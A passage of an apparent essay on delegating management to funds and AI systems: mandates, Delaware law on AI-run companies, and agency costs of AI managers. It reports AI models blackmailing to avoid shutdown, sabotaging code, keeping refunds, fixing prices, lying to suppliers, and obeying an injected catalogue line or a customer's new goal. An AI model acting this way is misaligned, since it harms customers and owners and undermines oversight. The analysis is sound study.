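If managers know more than owners, restricting them should lower returns. Institutional Investor's *The cost of constraint* describes research suggesting that common constraints can reduce returns by several percentage points, but evidence from real funds points to a much smaller loss. The size of the loss depends on how good the forbidden investments would have been.

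*Why constrain your mutual fund manager?* (Almazan, Brown and colleagues, 2004) examines American stock funds from 1994 to 2000. About 70 percent prohibited short selling (betting that a price will fall), and more than 90 percent prohibited buying with borrowed money. Restrictions were more common in funds that had more insiders on the board, were managed by a team, had a more experienced manager, or did not belong to a large fund group. Heavily and lightly restricted funds earned similar returns after adjusting for risk.

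One explanation is that restrictions replace other kinds of discipline. A board full of insiders may supervise less, and each member of a team may leave the work to colleagues. If each fund has chosen the restrictions that suit it, we should not expect restricted funds to perform worse.

*Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility* (He and Xiong, 2008; published in a journal in 2013) uses a model to explain why a narrow mandate can be best even when the manager sees good opportunities elsewhere. An investor hires a manager to research one market and sees only the results, not how hard he works. If the manager may invest anywhere, a good year could come from his research or from a lucky find in another market, so bonuses reward effort less reliably. The investor can solve this by penalising results that stray far from the chosen market's return, even when they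 are good.

Freedom also lets the manager take hidden risks. Suppose a side bet adds 2 percentage points to the fund's return in 95 percent of years and subtracts 50 points in the other 5 percent. The bet loses an average of 0.6 points a year. But the manager has a 60 percent chance of ten good years in a row, with a bonus in each, and the investor bears nearly all of the eventual loss. A steady gain of 2 points adds nothing to tracking error calculated from past returns, so that measure, the usual one, would not reveal the bet until it failed.

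He and Xiong conclude that only exceptionally talented managers should have broad mandates. This fits the trend towards narrower mandates and tighter tracking error limits that the Bank for International Settlements described in 2003, after interviews with more than 100 people in the industry. That conclusion fits less well with Almazan and colleagues' finding that experienced managers face more restrictions, although experienced managers are not necessarily talented.

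The model also assumes that the investor cannot see what the manager holds. He and Xiong defend this by pointing to rogue traders who hid their positions for years. An owner who is notified of every trade has less need for a narrow mandate, if she understands the trades.

A simpler explanation for the similar returns is that many restrictions do not bind, meaning managers would make the same choices without them. In *Investment Restrictions and Fund Performance*, Clifford, Fulkerson and colleagues (2014) doubted that mutual funds' restrictions were binding. In a paper with the same title, Fulkerson and Hong (2021) studied American funds that changed their rules between 1996 and 2011. The general move towards fewer restrictions raised neither performance nor the flow of new money, and risk did not change on average. Following the same funds as their rules change gives better evidence than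 comparing different funds. However, funds that removed restrictions were more likely to change managers, so some may have loosened their rules to suit a new manager.

### Unilever's pension fund goes to court

In 2001 a British court came close to ruling on what a mandate obliges a manager to achieve. Unilever's pension fund had hired Mercury Asset Management, which Merrill Lynch later bought, to manage £1 billion. According to the law firm CMS, Mercury's objective was to beat a benchmark by 1 percent over rolling three-year periods. The mandate also set a "downside risk tolerance" of 3 percent below the benchmark over any four consecutive quarters.

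In 1997 Unilever's pension fund, managed by Mercury, gained 9.9 percent while its benchmark gained 17.8 percent. In the first quarter of 1998 the fund gained 9.8 percent and the benchmark 11.2 percent. Over the 15 months, the fund grew by about 21 percent and the benchmark by 31 percent. The fund dismissed Mercury in March 1998, as The Irish Times' *Pension fund test case in court* reports, and later sued for £130 million. Although it had lost no money, it wanted compensation for the growth it had missed.

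Much of the dispute was about what the 3 percent meant. If it was a floor, Mercury had broken it in 1997 by almost 5 percentage points. But a risk specialist told PLANSPONSOR that it was a limit on tracking error. If the 1 percent is taken as the average yearly gain over the benchmark and results are normally distributed, a manager with a tracking error of 3 percent would fall more than 3 points short of the benchmark in about one year in eleven by bad luck alone, without breaching that limit.

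Even the second reading would not have helped Mercury much, because under it a shortfall of 7.9 points would happen only about once in 670 years. The fund was far more likely to have been taking more risk than a 3 percent tracking error implies.

The trustees had not followed that risk closely. The pension fund's chief investment officer admitted that she had only "cast her eye over" an important performance report. A former trustee testified that the trustees knew Mercury concentrated on a few British companies, but not how risky this was. Merrill's lawyers pointed out that the records of the trustees' meetings didn't mention the downside tolerance. The judge suggested that the targets were "nebulous".

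The two sides settled in December 2001 after eight weeks in court, so there was no judgment to guide later cases. Merrill admitted no liability but reportedly paid about £70 million. CMS explains that missing a performance target is not a breach of contract, because a target is not a guarantee. The pension fund had to show that a competent manager would not have done so badly and that negligence had caused the poor results. Observers expected more lawsuits to follow, but reportedly only one, by the Sainsbury's pension fund, recovered any money.

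Unilever's fund needed more than three years and a lawsuit to recover part of its claim, but it could dismiss a manager whenever it was dissatisfied. According to Just Food, it also dismissed Mercury's replacement, JP Morgan, after two years of disappointing results.

### Forty-four AI systems under one policy statement

Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, describe an arrangement in which 44 AI systems do the analysis that an institution's investment staff would normally do. The three authors also founded a company, Altbridge, so they may have a commercial interest in the idea. People write an investment policy statement, the document in which an institution sets out its objectives, risk tolerance, time horizon and permitted assets. The AI systems then work within it:

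1. One system judges the state of the economy.
2. Others forecast the return and risk of each of 18 asset classes, such as American growth shares or gold. Another estimates how the classes move together.
3. Twenty-one systems each build a portfolio by a different method. Nineteen use established methods, one looks for a new method, and one builds the portfolio that differs most from all the others.
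4. Each of the 21 reviews two other portfolios and then votes, giving points to its five favourites and taking points from its least favourite. A separate system acts as chief risk officer and checks the portfolios against the policy statement. The five with the best scores are then revised.
5. A system in the role of chief investment officer combines the portfolios and writes a memo for the human investment committee.

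The policy statement contains hard limits, which the systems may not break, and soft limits, which they may break if they explain why in the memo. San Francisco's pension fund gave human managers similar leeway. Its director told PLANSPONSOR that managers could step outside the guidelines if market conditions justified it, as long as they alerted the trustees.

Ang and colleagues ran the whole process once, for March 2026:

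| Term | Kind | Limit or target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted assets | Hard | 18 asset classes | Met |
| Tracking error against a 60/40 benchmark | Hard | At most 6% | 2.41% |
| Expected return | Soft | Inflation plus 3 to 4% | 6.87% before inflation |
| Expected volatility | Soft | 8 to 12% | 7.54%, too low |
| Largest fall from a peak | Soft | At most 25% | 25.6% in a simulation |

The portfolio missed two soft limits, so the committee would have to decide whether to accept it. It missed the first because the system acting as chief investment officer forecast a weak economy and set risk below the level in the policy statement. The second miss appeared in a simulation of how the same portfolio would have performed from 1996 to 2026. A limit on falls is hard to enforce without a simulation, because a 25 percent fall in a real fund can be observed only after the money has been lost.

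The researchers do not present the run as evidence of better returns. The benchmark, with 60 percent in shares and 40 percent in bonds, fell by 34.3 percent in the same simulation, mostly because it held more shares. A historical test would also prove little, since the language models were trained on text about past markets and may have memorized what happened. Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, reports that JPMorgan's AI systems beat a 60/40 portfolio in every test, but that the bank's researchers could not rule out the same problem.

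### Measuring the room and how much of it is used

The March run suggests that an owner could measure how much discretion a mandate leaves any manager, human or AI, and how much of that discretion the manager uses.

A manager's room is the range of portfolios that the mandate allows. In the example with a 15 percent standard deviation, a 6 percent limit allowed anything from 20 to 100 percent in shares. If shares return 20 percent in a year and bonds return nothing, a $1 billion fund earns $40 million at the low end of that range and $200 million at the high end, so the manager's choice can change the year's result by $160 million. A brokerage customer who tells an AI system which stock to buy leaves the system almost no room.

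An owner can measure how much of the tracking error limit a manager uses by dividing the actual tracking error by the limit. In the March run this was 2.41/6, or 40 percent. The portfolio held 44.9 percent in shares, 15.1 percentage points less than the benchmark. If shares have a standard deviation of 15 percent, that difference alone would give a tracking error of about 2.3 percent, so the decision to hold fewer shares probably explains most of the total.

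Low use of a limit can mean that the manager is cautious or that the limit is too wide to matter. If the manager is an AI system, the owner can test this by rerunning it on the same data with limits of 2, 4 and 6 percent. The March portfolio would break a 2 percent limit, so the system would have to choose a different one. If the 4 and 6 percent limits led to much the same portfolio, neither would be restraining the system. The owner would need several runs at each limit, because these systems can give different answers to the same question.

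Trustees should also track over time how much of the mandate's risk limit the manager uses. If use rose from 40 to 95 percent in a year of calm markets, the manager would have become much bolder without breaking any rule, and the trustees should ask why.

Ang and colleagues point out that an institution can make the same AI systems more or less independent by loosening or tightening the policy statement. The people who can amend that document decide how much management to delegate, even if they never choose an investment. But they need to know how the systems use the discretion they are given. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, report that 88 percent of the finance professionals they surveyed had no working governance framework for AI systems that act on their own.

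### A system that rewrites the others

One of the 44 AI systems, which Ang and colleagues call the meta agent, can change how the others work. After each rebalancing, it compares their forecasts with actual returns over the past three years, looks for systematic mistakes, and edits the other systems' code and written instructions. A person must approve changes above a set size. The meta agent can make smaller ones by itself but must record them all. It may not edit the policy statement or the files that make the other systems comply with it.

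In practice, people may find out about changes after they happen. In a post also called *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Azimbayev writes that the meta agent releases a new version over a weekend and "I find out what changed on Monday."

Edits that are each too small to need approval can add up to a large change. If each edit moves 0.5 percent of the fund from bonds to shares, twenty edits move 10 percent without anyone's approval. The same move gave Harrow's fund a tracking error of 1.5 percent. The institution could prevent this by also limiting the total effect of all edits since a person last reviewed the system.

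CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026), a commentary on the research, raises the related concern that a small edit to a system's instructions can change its behaviour far more than anyone expected. It also warns that if one system misreads the policy statement, the systems after it may treat the mistake as fact. Having the systems vote would offer little protection if they all run on the same language model, because they may all make the same mistake. Ang and colleagues share this last worry and suggest using models from several providers. They leave calculations to ordinary code, which makes a numerical limit such as 6 percent fairly easy to enforce. A limit that needs interpretation, such as a ban on "speculative" investments, would be easier to misread.

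### Bad choices that break no rule

A mandate excludes some portfolios but doesn't rank the ones that remain. Suppose two funds follow the same share index, and one charges 0.05 percent a year while the other charges 0.5 percent. Both are on Harrow's list of permitted assets, and their returns move almost identically. If the manager puts $400 million into the expensive one, the pension fund loses an extra $1.8 million a year. The loss is so steady that it adds almost nothing to tracking error. Somebody has to compare the manager's choice with the permitted alternatives to catch the loss.

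The policy statement left many choices open in the March run. The 21 portfolio-building systems ranked maximum diversification first and holding each asset class in proportion to its market value nineteenth. The system acting as chief investment officer gave the nineteenth-placed method the largest weight, 11.1 percent, and the top-ranked method only 3.1 percent. It gave more weight to portfolios close to the average of all 21 because expected returns were so uncertain. Ang and colleagues defend this as a sensible way to avoid relying on one method. They may be right, but the policy statement would also have allowed the system to favor the top-ranked method.

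Owners also have objectives they never write down. Harrow's trustees would probably not want the pension fund to invest heavily in other toolmakers and steel companies, because a slump in the industry could then shrink the fund just when Harrow could least afford to top it up. A human manager who had worked with Harrow for years might know this without being told, and an AI system might work it out, though the mandate doesn't require the system to do so.

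The trustees could look for such gaps before they hand over any money. They could ask the AI system for twenty very different portfolios that all comply with the mandate, and decide which ones they would refuse to own. If they reject one because a third of it is in steel, they have forgotten to limit how much can be invested in a single industry.

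## Can an AI system legally be in control of a company?

Harrow's trustees can hand the pension fund to a manager because they can still change the mandate or end the contract. Harrow's directors have less freedom to hand over the company. In Delaware they may rely on advice from an AI system, but they may not surrender their authority to it, and software cannot sit on a board. Law professors disagree about whether somebody could set up a company with no human in charge, and no court appears to have ruled on such a company.

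### What a board may leave to software

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts a company's business under the management or direction of its board. Because the board can direct the business without managing it itself, Harrow's directors can let employees choose steel suppliers, and those employees may use an AI system to make the choice.

Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. This protection refers to people, so it may not cover directors who take a recommendation straight from an AI system. Harrow's directors are probably safer if its finance director checks the system's work and signs the report.

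Under the business judgment rule, judges normally don't second-guess directors who made an informed decision in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it lost a lot of money. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) argues that directors deserve this deference only if AI tools support human judgment rather than replace it. The European Union's AI Act doesn't regulate boards, but it requires companies that use AI for purposes such as hiring and lending to supervise it and document the risks. Montagnani and Passador worry that this oversight will become a formality. Suppose an AI system recommends closing one of Harrow's factories. A board that approves the closure in five minutes could attach the same forty-page risk assessment as a board that spent a day testing the forecasts.

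Directors remain responsible for oversight after they delegate. Since the Caremark decision of 1996, directors of Delaware corporations have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious legal problems. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines a tax preparation company whose algorithm reads the tax code and updates its own advice. The board would have to decide whether human specialists should check the updates. Fagan expects that once the algorithm is better than the specialists, directors could meet this duty by making sure it stays better.

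The law professor Katja Langenbucher is stricter. By Fagan's account, she argues that a board must keep some discretion to overrule the AI systems it delegates to, and that courts should apply different levels of scrutiny to boards' use of them. Her condition covers a risk that a test of accuracy would miss, because an algorithm could apply the tax code perfectly and still recommend schemes that the directors consider too aggressive.

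### When delegation becomes abdication

The leading Delaware case on abdication is Grimes v. Donald (1996). James Donald, the chief executive of DSC Communications, had a contract that let him leave with a large payout if he believed in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably in his work. A shareholder sued, arguing that the directors had given away their authority. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that a board may not delegate the duties at the heart of management, but found that this board hadn't done so, because it could still overrule Donald, though that might be expensive. The court left open the possibility that, in an extreme case, a contract could amount to abdication if in practice it prevented a board from doing its job.

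If a contract requires Harrow, an $800 million company, to pay $2 million if it takes decisions back from an AI system, its directors are in roughly the position of DSC's board. If the payment is $700 million, a court might find that they had abdicated. It is less clear what a court would do if the directors had never signed such a contract and Harrow had become dependent on the system over ten years.

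In 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down an agreement that required the board of the investment bank Moelis & Company to get its founder's approval for a long list of decisions. The court held that such broad restrictions belonged in the company's charter. Within months the legislature passed section 122(18), which allows such agreements with current or future shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court later reversed the ruling because the shareholder who challenged the agreement had sued too late.

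The new section probably does little for an AI provider that sells Harrow a service and owns no shares. But a founder could obtain the approval rights in her own name and formally hold the veto, while always following an AI system's advice on how to use it.

German law makes owners partly responsible for who runs their company. The managing director of a GmbH, the usual German limited company, must be human. LoPucki (2018) notes in *Algorithmic Entities* that shareholders who intentionally or through gross negligence let a person who may not be a director run the company are liable to it for certain damage. Before applying this rule to software, a court would have to decide whether software counts as a "person". If it doesn't, an owner who hands the business to software might escape the liability she would face for handing it to a disqualified human.

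### Companies without human directors

Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, meaning humans, and other American states have similar rules. International Holding Company, in the United Arab Emirates, has an AI system that observes its board but is not a member of it.

*Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History* (Watson, 2021) summarises John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller's account of how the law could go further, first with "self-driving" subsidiaries and then with whole companies that have no human directors. They see the choice of goals as a central problem, because an algorithm may pursue a goal too rigorously. They would hold the company, rather than the software's seller, liable for the algorithm's failures, and would require the company to buy insurance.

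Watson thinks control by AI would be less radical than it sounds. Companies have been largely separate from the people behind them since the seventeenth century, when the English East India Company's board became responsible for the shareholders' capital rather than for the shareholders themselves. But human directors have reputations and savings to lose, which gives them reasons for caution that software lacks.

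LoPucki argues that Delaware already allows companies without human directors, because section 141(a) permits exceptions in a company's certificate of incorporation. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate provides that it has no board and that another company, BA 230 LLC, manages it. Delaware granted the charter, which is good evidence that the filing office will accept such a document, but not that a judge would uphold it. Fagan reads the law as requiring a board of humans.

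### Bayern's memberless company

BA 230 LLC is a limited liability company (LLC), a type of company whose owners, called members, can set most of its rules in a private operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has used this flexibility to design a company that follows software and has no members.

Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, expects that if you asked a hundred lawyers whether software could buy a house, they would probably all say no. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, explains how it could do so in practice:

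1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act as a particular piece of software determines.
3. She transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the company.
4. She withdraws, leaving the company without members.

The company, not the software, is the legal person. It owns the property and signs the contracts, and its operating agreement gives legal force to the software's decisions. The software could be quite simple. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) gives the example of a program that runs vending machines. It could pay people in bitcoin to install and refill them, so it wouldn't need a bank account. If somebody sued the company, it would lose by default unless it responded, but the founder could hire a lawyer in advance.

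### Would courts allow it?

The founder's withdrawal is the most doubtful step. Under a model law that many states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern and Fagan both point out that this rule is not on the model law's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change. New York's limit is 180 days "or such other period as is provided in the operating agreement".

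Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, disputes Bayern's reading. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so Scherer argues that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same law allows an LLC to exist without members for a while. Virginia even allows LLCs to be formed without members.

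Bayern's reading of the wording is more convincing than Scherer's. But Scherer also expects judges to reject a result that legislators plainly never intended, and that objection is harder to answer from the text. Fagan thinks the law likely prohibits companies without human managers, and is uncertain whether a memberless LLC could lawfully last beyond the 90 days.

Bayern describes two alternatives in which an LLC still formally has members. In one, the founder sets up two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Corporations usually can't vote shares that they hold in themselves through a subsidiary, but LLC laws typically have no such rule.

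The other option is to have so many members that they can never agree. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers, in which any new decision needs 990 votes. The founder pays 20 of them to promise to vote no every time. At most 980 members can vote yes, so nothing passes unless at least 10 of the 20 break their promise. The members have all the votes, but as long as the 20 keep their word, none of the others can affect what the software does.

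If one state lets an AI system control a company, that is enough, because other states normally leave a company's internal rules to the state that chartered it. By 2021, several states had changed their laws to accommodate businesses run entirely by code, according to Reyes (2021).

### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki accepts much of Bayern's legal analysis and finds it alarming. Software without a company can steal money, but it can't easily rent an office, sue a customer or open a bank account. A company gives it a lawful identity to do these things. LoPucki expects software-controlled companies to do best in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over human-controlled companies because a court cannot imprison them and they can easily copy themselves.

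LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90 percent chance of banning AI-controlled companies. If such a company had a copy in each jurisdiction, one copy would survive on average. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one jurisdiction allows these companies is about 65 percent.

Bayern argued that software gains little from a memberless company, because it can already do almost as much with one willing person's help. LoPucki answers that even an unscrupulous person will usually refuse to do some things and can go to prison. Removing that person does make a real difference, though a criminal who wants to use AI already has many ways to do so.

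In practice, governments often don't know who controls the companies they charter. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, thinks that American and European rules on disclosing companies' real owners have partly solved this problem. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the American reporting requirement.

### A business that nobody owns

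Fagan focuses more on what happens to managers and owners as software takes over ordinary decisions than on crime. Owners give managers discretion because they can't foresee everything. If Harrow's owners told a manager to buy steel at a fixed price, he would overpay when the market fell. If they told him always to buy the cheapest steel, he might choose a supplier about to go bankrupt. When software can take all of this into account, owners have less reason to rely on a manager's discretion.

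Fagan expects the remaining managers to resemble trustees, whose main task is to protect the property. Courts would then spend less time on whether managers exercised good business judgment and more on whether they kept the assets safe. Fagan concedes that no corporation has yet eliminated managerial discretion, because no one can foresee every change.

Ownership could become uncertain too. Fagan describes an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers and collects the fees. If the record of its owner disappeared, the newsletter would keep running. Means had distinguished owning a business from controlling it, but this business might have nobody able to do either. Some owners could also hide to avoid tax, which would let them undercut competitors who pay it.

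Fagan would use old rules of property law to decide who owns an AI system. The owner of a cow owns its calf, so the owner of an AI system would also own any system it created, if anyone could trace the connection. Otherwise, whoever first gained decrypted access to a system on a cloud provider's servers and took custody of it could become its owner. If the system wasn't worth capturing, the government or a charity could offer a bounty for doing so. These rules would give someone a reason to look after abandoned software, but they could also reward people for breaking into systems whose owners merely value their privacy.

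### A human-controlled company on top

Brensing proposes that an AI system run an operating company with a restricted purpose, owned by a holding company under human control. The holding company would bear the ultimate liability and could end the arrangement. A pilot with limited companies in the European Union is in development.

This resembles a corporate pyramid, except that the arrangement is meant to keep people in control. The holding company would probably also have to include the operating company in its accounts. Courts and creditors would know whom to pursue, whereas they might not with a memberless LLC. But the holding company's directors could still come to depend on the AI system, as Harrow's could.

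### Whose name is on the record

The law also hasn't settled whether an account holder may appoint an AI system to act for her if the platform objects. Robinhood permits it, but another broker could insist that customers place their own orders. *Delegation Rights* compares leaving the choice to the platform, leaving it to the user, and protecting access only for AI systems certified to meet standards such as keeping auditable records and stopping when the user withdraws permission. Its model favours certification in many cases, because a platform might block useful competitors while a user might ignore risks to other people. Its simulations are illustrative and don't settle any actual dispute.

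Under the law, including Delaware's definition of a controlling stockholder, the controller is nearly always a human or a company, partly because software can't own property or pay damages. Legal records are therefore good evidence of who is responsible, but they may not show who makes the decisions.

An investigator looking into Bayern's company with 1,000 members could learn its name and address from the certificate filed with the state. To learn that the company follows software, she would need the operating agreement, which is private. She would also have to find out about the 20 members who had sold their votes.

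## Does an AI manager cause the losses that a human manager causes?

A company is responsible for what its AI system does, so its owners need to know which losses to expect. Agency theory is mostly about people who want money, comfort or a career. An AI system has little use for these, so some of the losses that human managers cause are smaller with an AI manager. But AI systems that ran a shop and a café in 2026 lost money, largely because they forgot things and made poor judgements. In simulations, some of the most profitable systems lied and fixed prices.

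### Five familiar sources of loss

The simplest loss is self-dealing. A manager at Harrow Tools might buy overpriced steel from her brother's firm. An AI system has no relatives to favor and spends nothing on itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* assumes that it has no interests of its own, which may go too far. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls earlier experiments in which AI models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown, and adds new cases in which models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. These were test scenarios, so they show that a system can act as if it wanted to stay in use, but not how often one would do so in ordinary purchasing.

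Managers may also work less hard than owners would like. Software doesn't get bored, but it can leave work undone. Luna, the AI system in charge of Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, wrote a lateness policy for the staff, forgot it, and needed a reminder before dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. An owner who saw only the late shifts might have thought the manager was lazy. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that people reviewed the decision and carried it out, and that AI systems have trouble acting without direct prompts.

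Empire-building is less of a danger with an AI manager. Running a larger company usually brings a chief executive more pay and prestige, which tempts some to overpay for acquisitions. An AI system gets neither, though it may still expand the company too much if its instructions reward growth.

Human managers can also be too cautious. Suppose Harrow could launch a product with an even chance of gaining $60 million or losing $40 million. The average result is a gain of $10 million, and shareholders who also own shares in a hundred other companies would want to launch it. A chief executive who expects to lose her job if the product fails may refuse. An AI system has no job to protect, but it could still take too little risk or too much. Harrow could test for this by offering it the same project at different odds in a simulation.

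Hidden information, the last source of loss, remains when the manager is an AI system. Owners hire managers partly because managers know more than they do, and an AI system that reads thousands of suppliers' pages will also have information its owner doesn't.

### Share options for software

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists the usual ways to align a manager's interests with the owner's, including bonuses, deferred pay and profit sharing. These work on people who want money. Giving Harrow's purchasing system a thousand shares would presumably not change which steel it buys.

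A developer could try to train a system to value having its own money. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve. A system that valued its own freedom might also resist being shut down.

Firing a bad manager ends the losses he causes, and the prospect of being fired makes other managers more careful. Replacing an AI system also ends the losses it causes, but the prospect of being replaced probably doesn't make the system more careful. A threat to switch providers works better, because the provider wants to keep its customers and can change the system.

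Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem, because an AI system is more likely to lack competence than motivation. So far, evidence from real businesses run by AI systems mostly supports this.

### A café, a shop and a simulated vending machine

In April 2026 Andon Labs put Mona, an AI system running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. Its instructions were to make a profit, be friendly and work out the details by itself. Human baristas served the customers and received Mona's directions through a messaging service. In less than a month the café took in $5,700, while Mona spent more than $16,000 of the budget, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

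Mona arranged electricity and internet, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

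Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed some of this on the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. When an old order drops out of that text, Mona can no longer take it into account. The owner loses money, as she would with a dishonest manager, but nobody ordered the surplus rubber gloves for personal gain.

The first month was a harsh test because some of the spending went on setting up the café, but the café was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's running costs equalled or exceeded the takings. Plenty of cafés fail, so it is hard to tell how much of this was Mona's fault without a similar café under a human manager for comparison.

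The shop in San Francisco also lost money, though its employees were content, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. Soon after the shop opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely (KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). One founder, Axel Backlund, said that Luna could do each task individually but might lack something more strategic. Luna resisted customers better than the vending machine that journalists had manipulated. A visitor quoted in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) couldn't get Luna to reveal its margins and had little success bargaining over a $75 hoodie.

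AI systems have done much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending business for a year, with instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000 across five runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500.

Some of that profit came from bad conduct. Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a simulated customer for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The model also agreed with a rival machine to charge three dollars for bottled water.

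Agency costs include only what the owner loses, and here the customers lost. But a real owner could be fined for price-fixing, and some customers wouldn't return, so the simulated profit probably overstates what she would keep.

Later models varied. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in May 2026, Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than its predecessors and earned less. The next month, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote, and it fixed prices in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other simulations (Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*). Opus 5 then set a record while inventing suppliers' bids and ignoring refunds (TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, 2026). A few models in one company's simulation can't show that honest systems must earn less, but an owner who chose a system by its simulated profit could end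 up with a dishonest one.

### Objectives that nobody can write out in full

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what to do in every situation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared an AI system's objective to such a contract. People fill the gaps in contracts with law and custom. If Harrow tells a human manager to maximise profit, the manager knows without being told that she must still pay the refunds she has promised. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build AI systems that could fill gaps in the same way.

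Opus 4.6 agreed to the refund, so it seems to have learned the custom, but it then put the written target ahead of that custom. Owners may therefore have to specify which unwritten rules take priority over the target, which is difficult because they can't list them all.

An objective can also go wrong because of how success is measured. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes giving a system an imperfect objective from reward hacking, in which the system exploits loopholes in the measure of success. If Harrow judges its customer service system by how quickly it closes complaints, the system may close them without solving the customers' problems.

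Other people can even give an AI manager a new goal. A customer of one of Andon Labs' real vending machines asked the AI system running it to include a trust score and a business score in every message. The system then focused far more on these scores than on profit, and offered credits that amounted to a loan on terrible terms. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of its systems had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff, and that they often put pleasing customers first. A human manager might do this in the hope of tips or an easier day, whereas the system had apparently adopted the customer's goal.

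### What the owner doesn't see

*Data Governance* describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose AI system may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. One supplier's web catalogue contains a line telling readers to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The system follows this instruction and pays that supplier 20 percent more than the market price forty times before the monthly review. Every order is within the limit, yet the overpayment could reach about 333,000 rupees. The invoices look ordinary, and the manufacturer would have to read the catalogue page to discover why the system had ignored the rival's quotes.

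More information can be lost when AI systems delegate to each other. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that these systems can have private information and conflicting goals, much as people do. In an illustration from *Data Governance*, each system in a chain loses 3 percent of the intention passed to it, so 14 percent of the owner's original intention is gone after five systems and 26 percent after ten.

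Owners may also be unaware of the AI provider's interests. Kolt points out that profit-seeking companies build the leading systems and that users may not know about conflicts of interest. One possible remedy is to presume a system disloyal until it can explain how its actions serve the user.

A provider can cause losses without being disloyal. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes a customer's power to revoke a system's authority from the power to shut the system down, which the provider may hold. Suppose a provider retires an unpopular model while Harrow is using it to negotiate a year's supply of steel. The provider may have an ordinary business reason, but Harrow could still end up with a worse contract.

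### One flaw, ten thousand owners

Suppose 10,000 owners each employ a human manager who has a 1 percent chance of making a $1,000 mistake this year. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 owners lose $1,000 each, or about $100,000 in total. Now suppose all the owners use the same AI system, and there is a 1 percent chance that it has a flaw causing this mistake in every account. Most likely nobody loses anything, but if the system has the flaw, all 10,000 owners lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total.

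The expected loss is $10 per owner in both cases, so no individual owner has much reason to pay for a different system. The provider has more reason to worry, because it might be able to compensate 100 customers but not 10,000. Each owner could also lose more when many accounts make the same mistake at once. If the mistake is to sell a thinly traded share, thousands of accounts selling together would push the price down.

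A shared AI system has one advantage over human managers, who would each have to learn from their own mistakes. If 10,000 owners use the same system, one of them is likely to notice a flaw early, and the provider can then correct it for everyone.

### Are AI systems easier to check?

An AI system can keep a much fuller record of its work than a person does. Andon Labs could read the reason Opus 4.6 gave for keeping the refund, but nobody has such a record of what a chief executive was thinking when he bought his cousin's land. Researchers can also run the same simulated year five times or give it to a different model, which they can't do with a human manager. An AI system doesn't need perks or severance pay. If records and tests are good enough, delegating to AI could have lower agency costs than delegating to people.

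Somebody still has to decide how much to check. *Data Governance* offers a simple model in which *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* is the expected loss from an unreviewed one, and *β* measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The cost per action is

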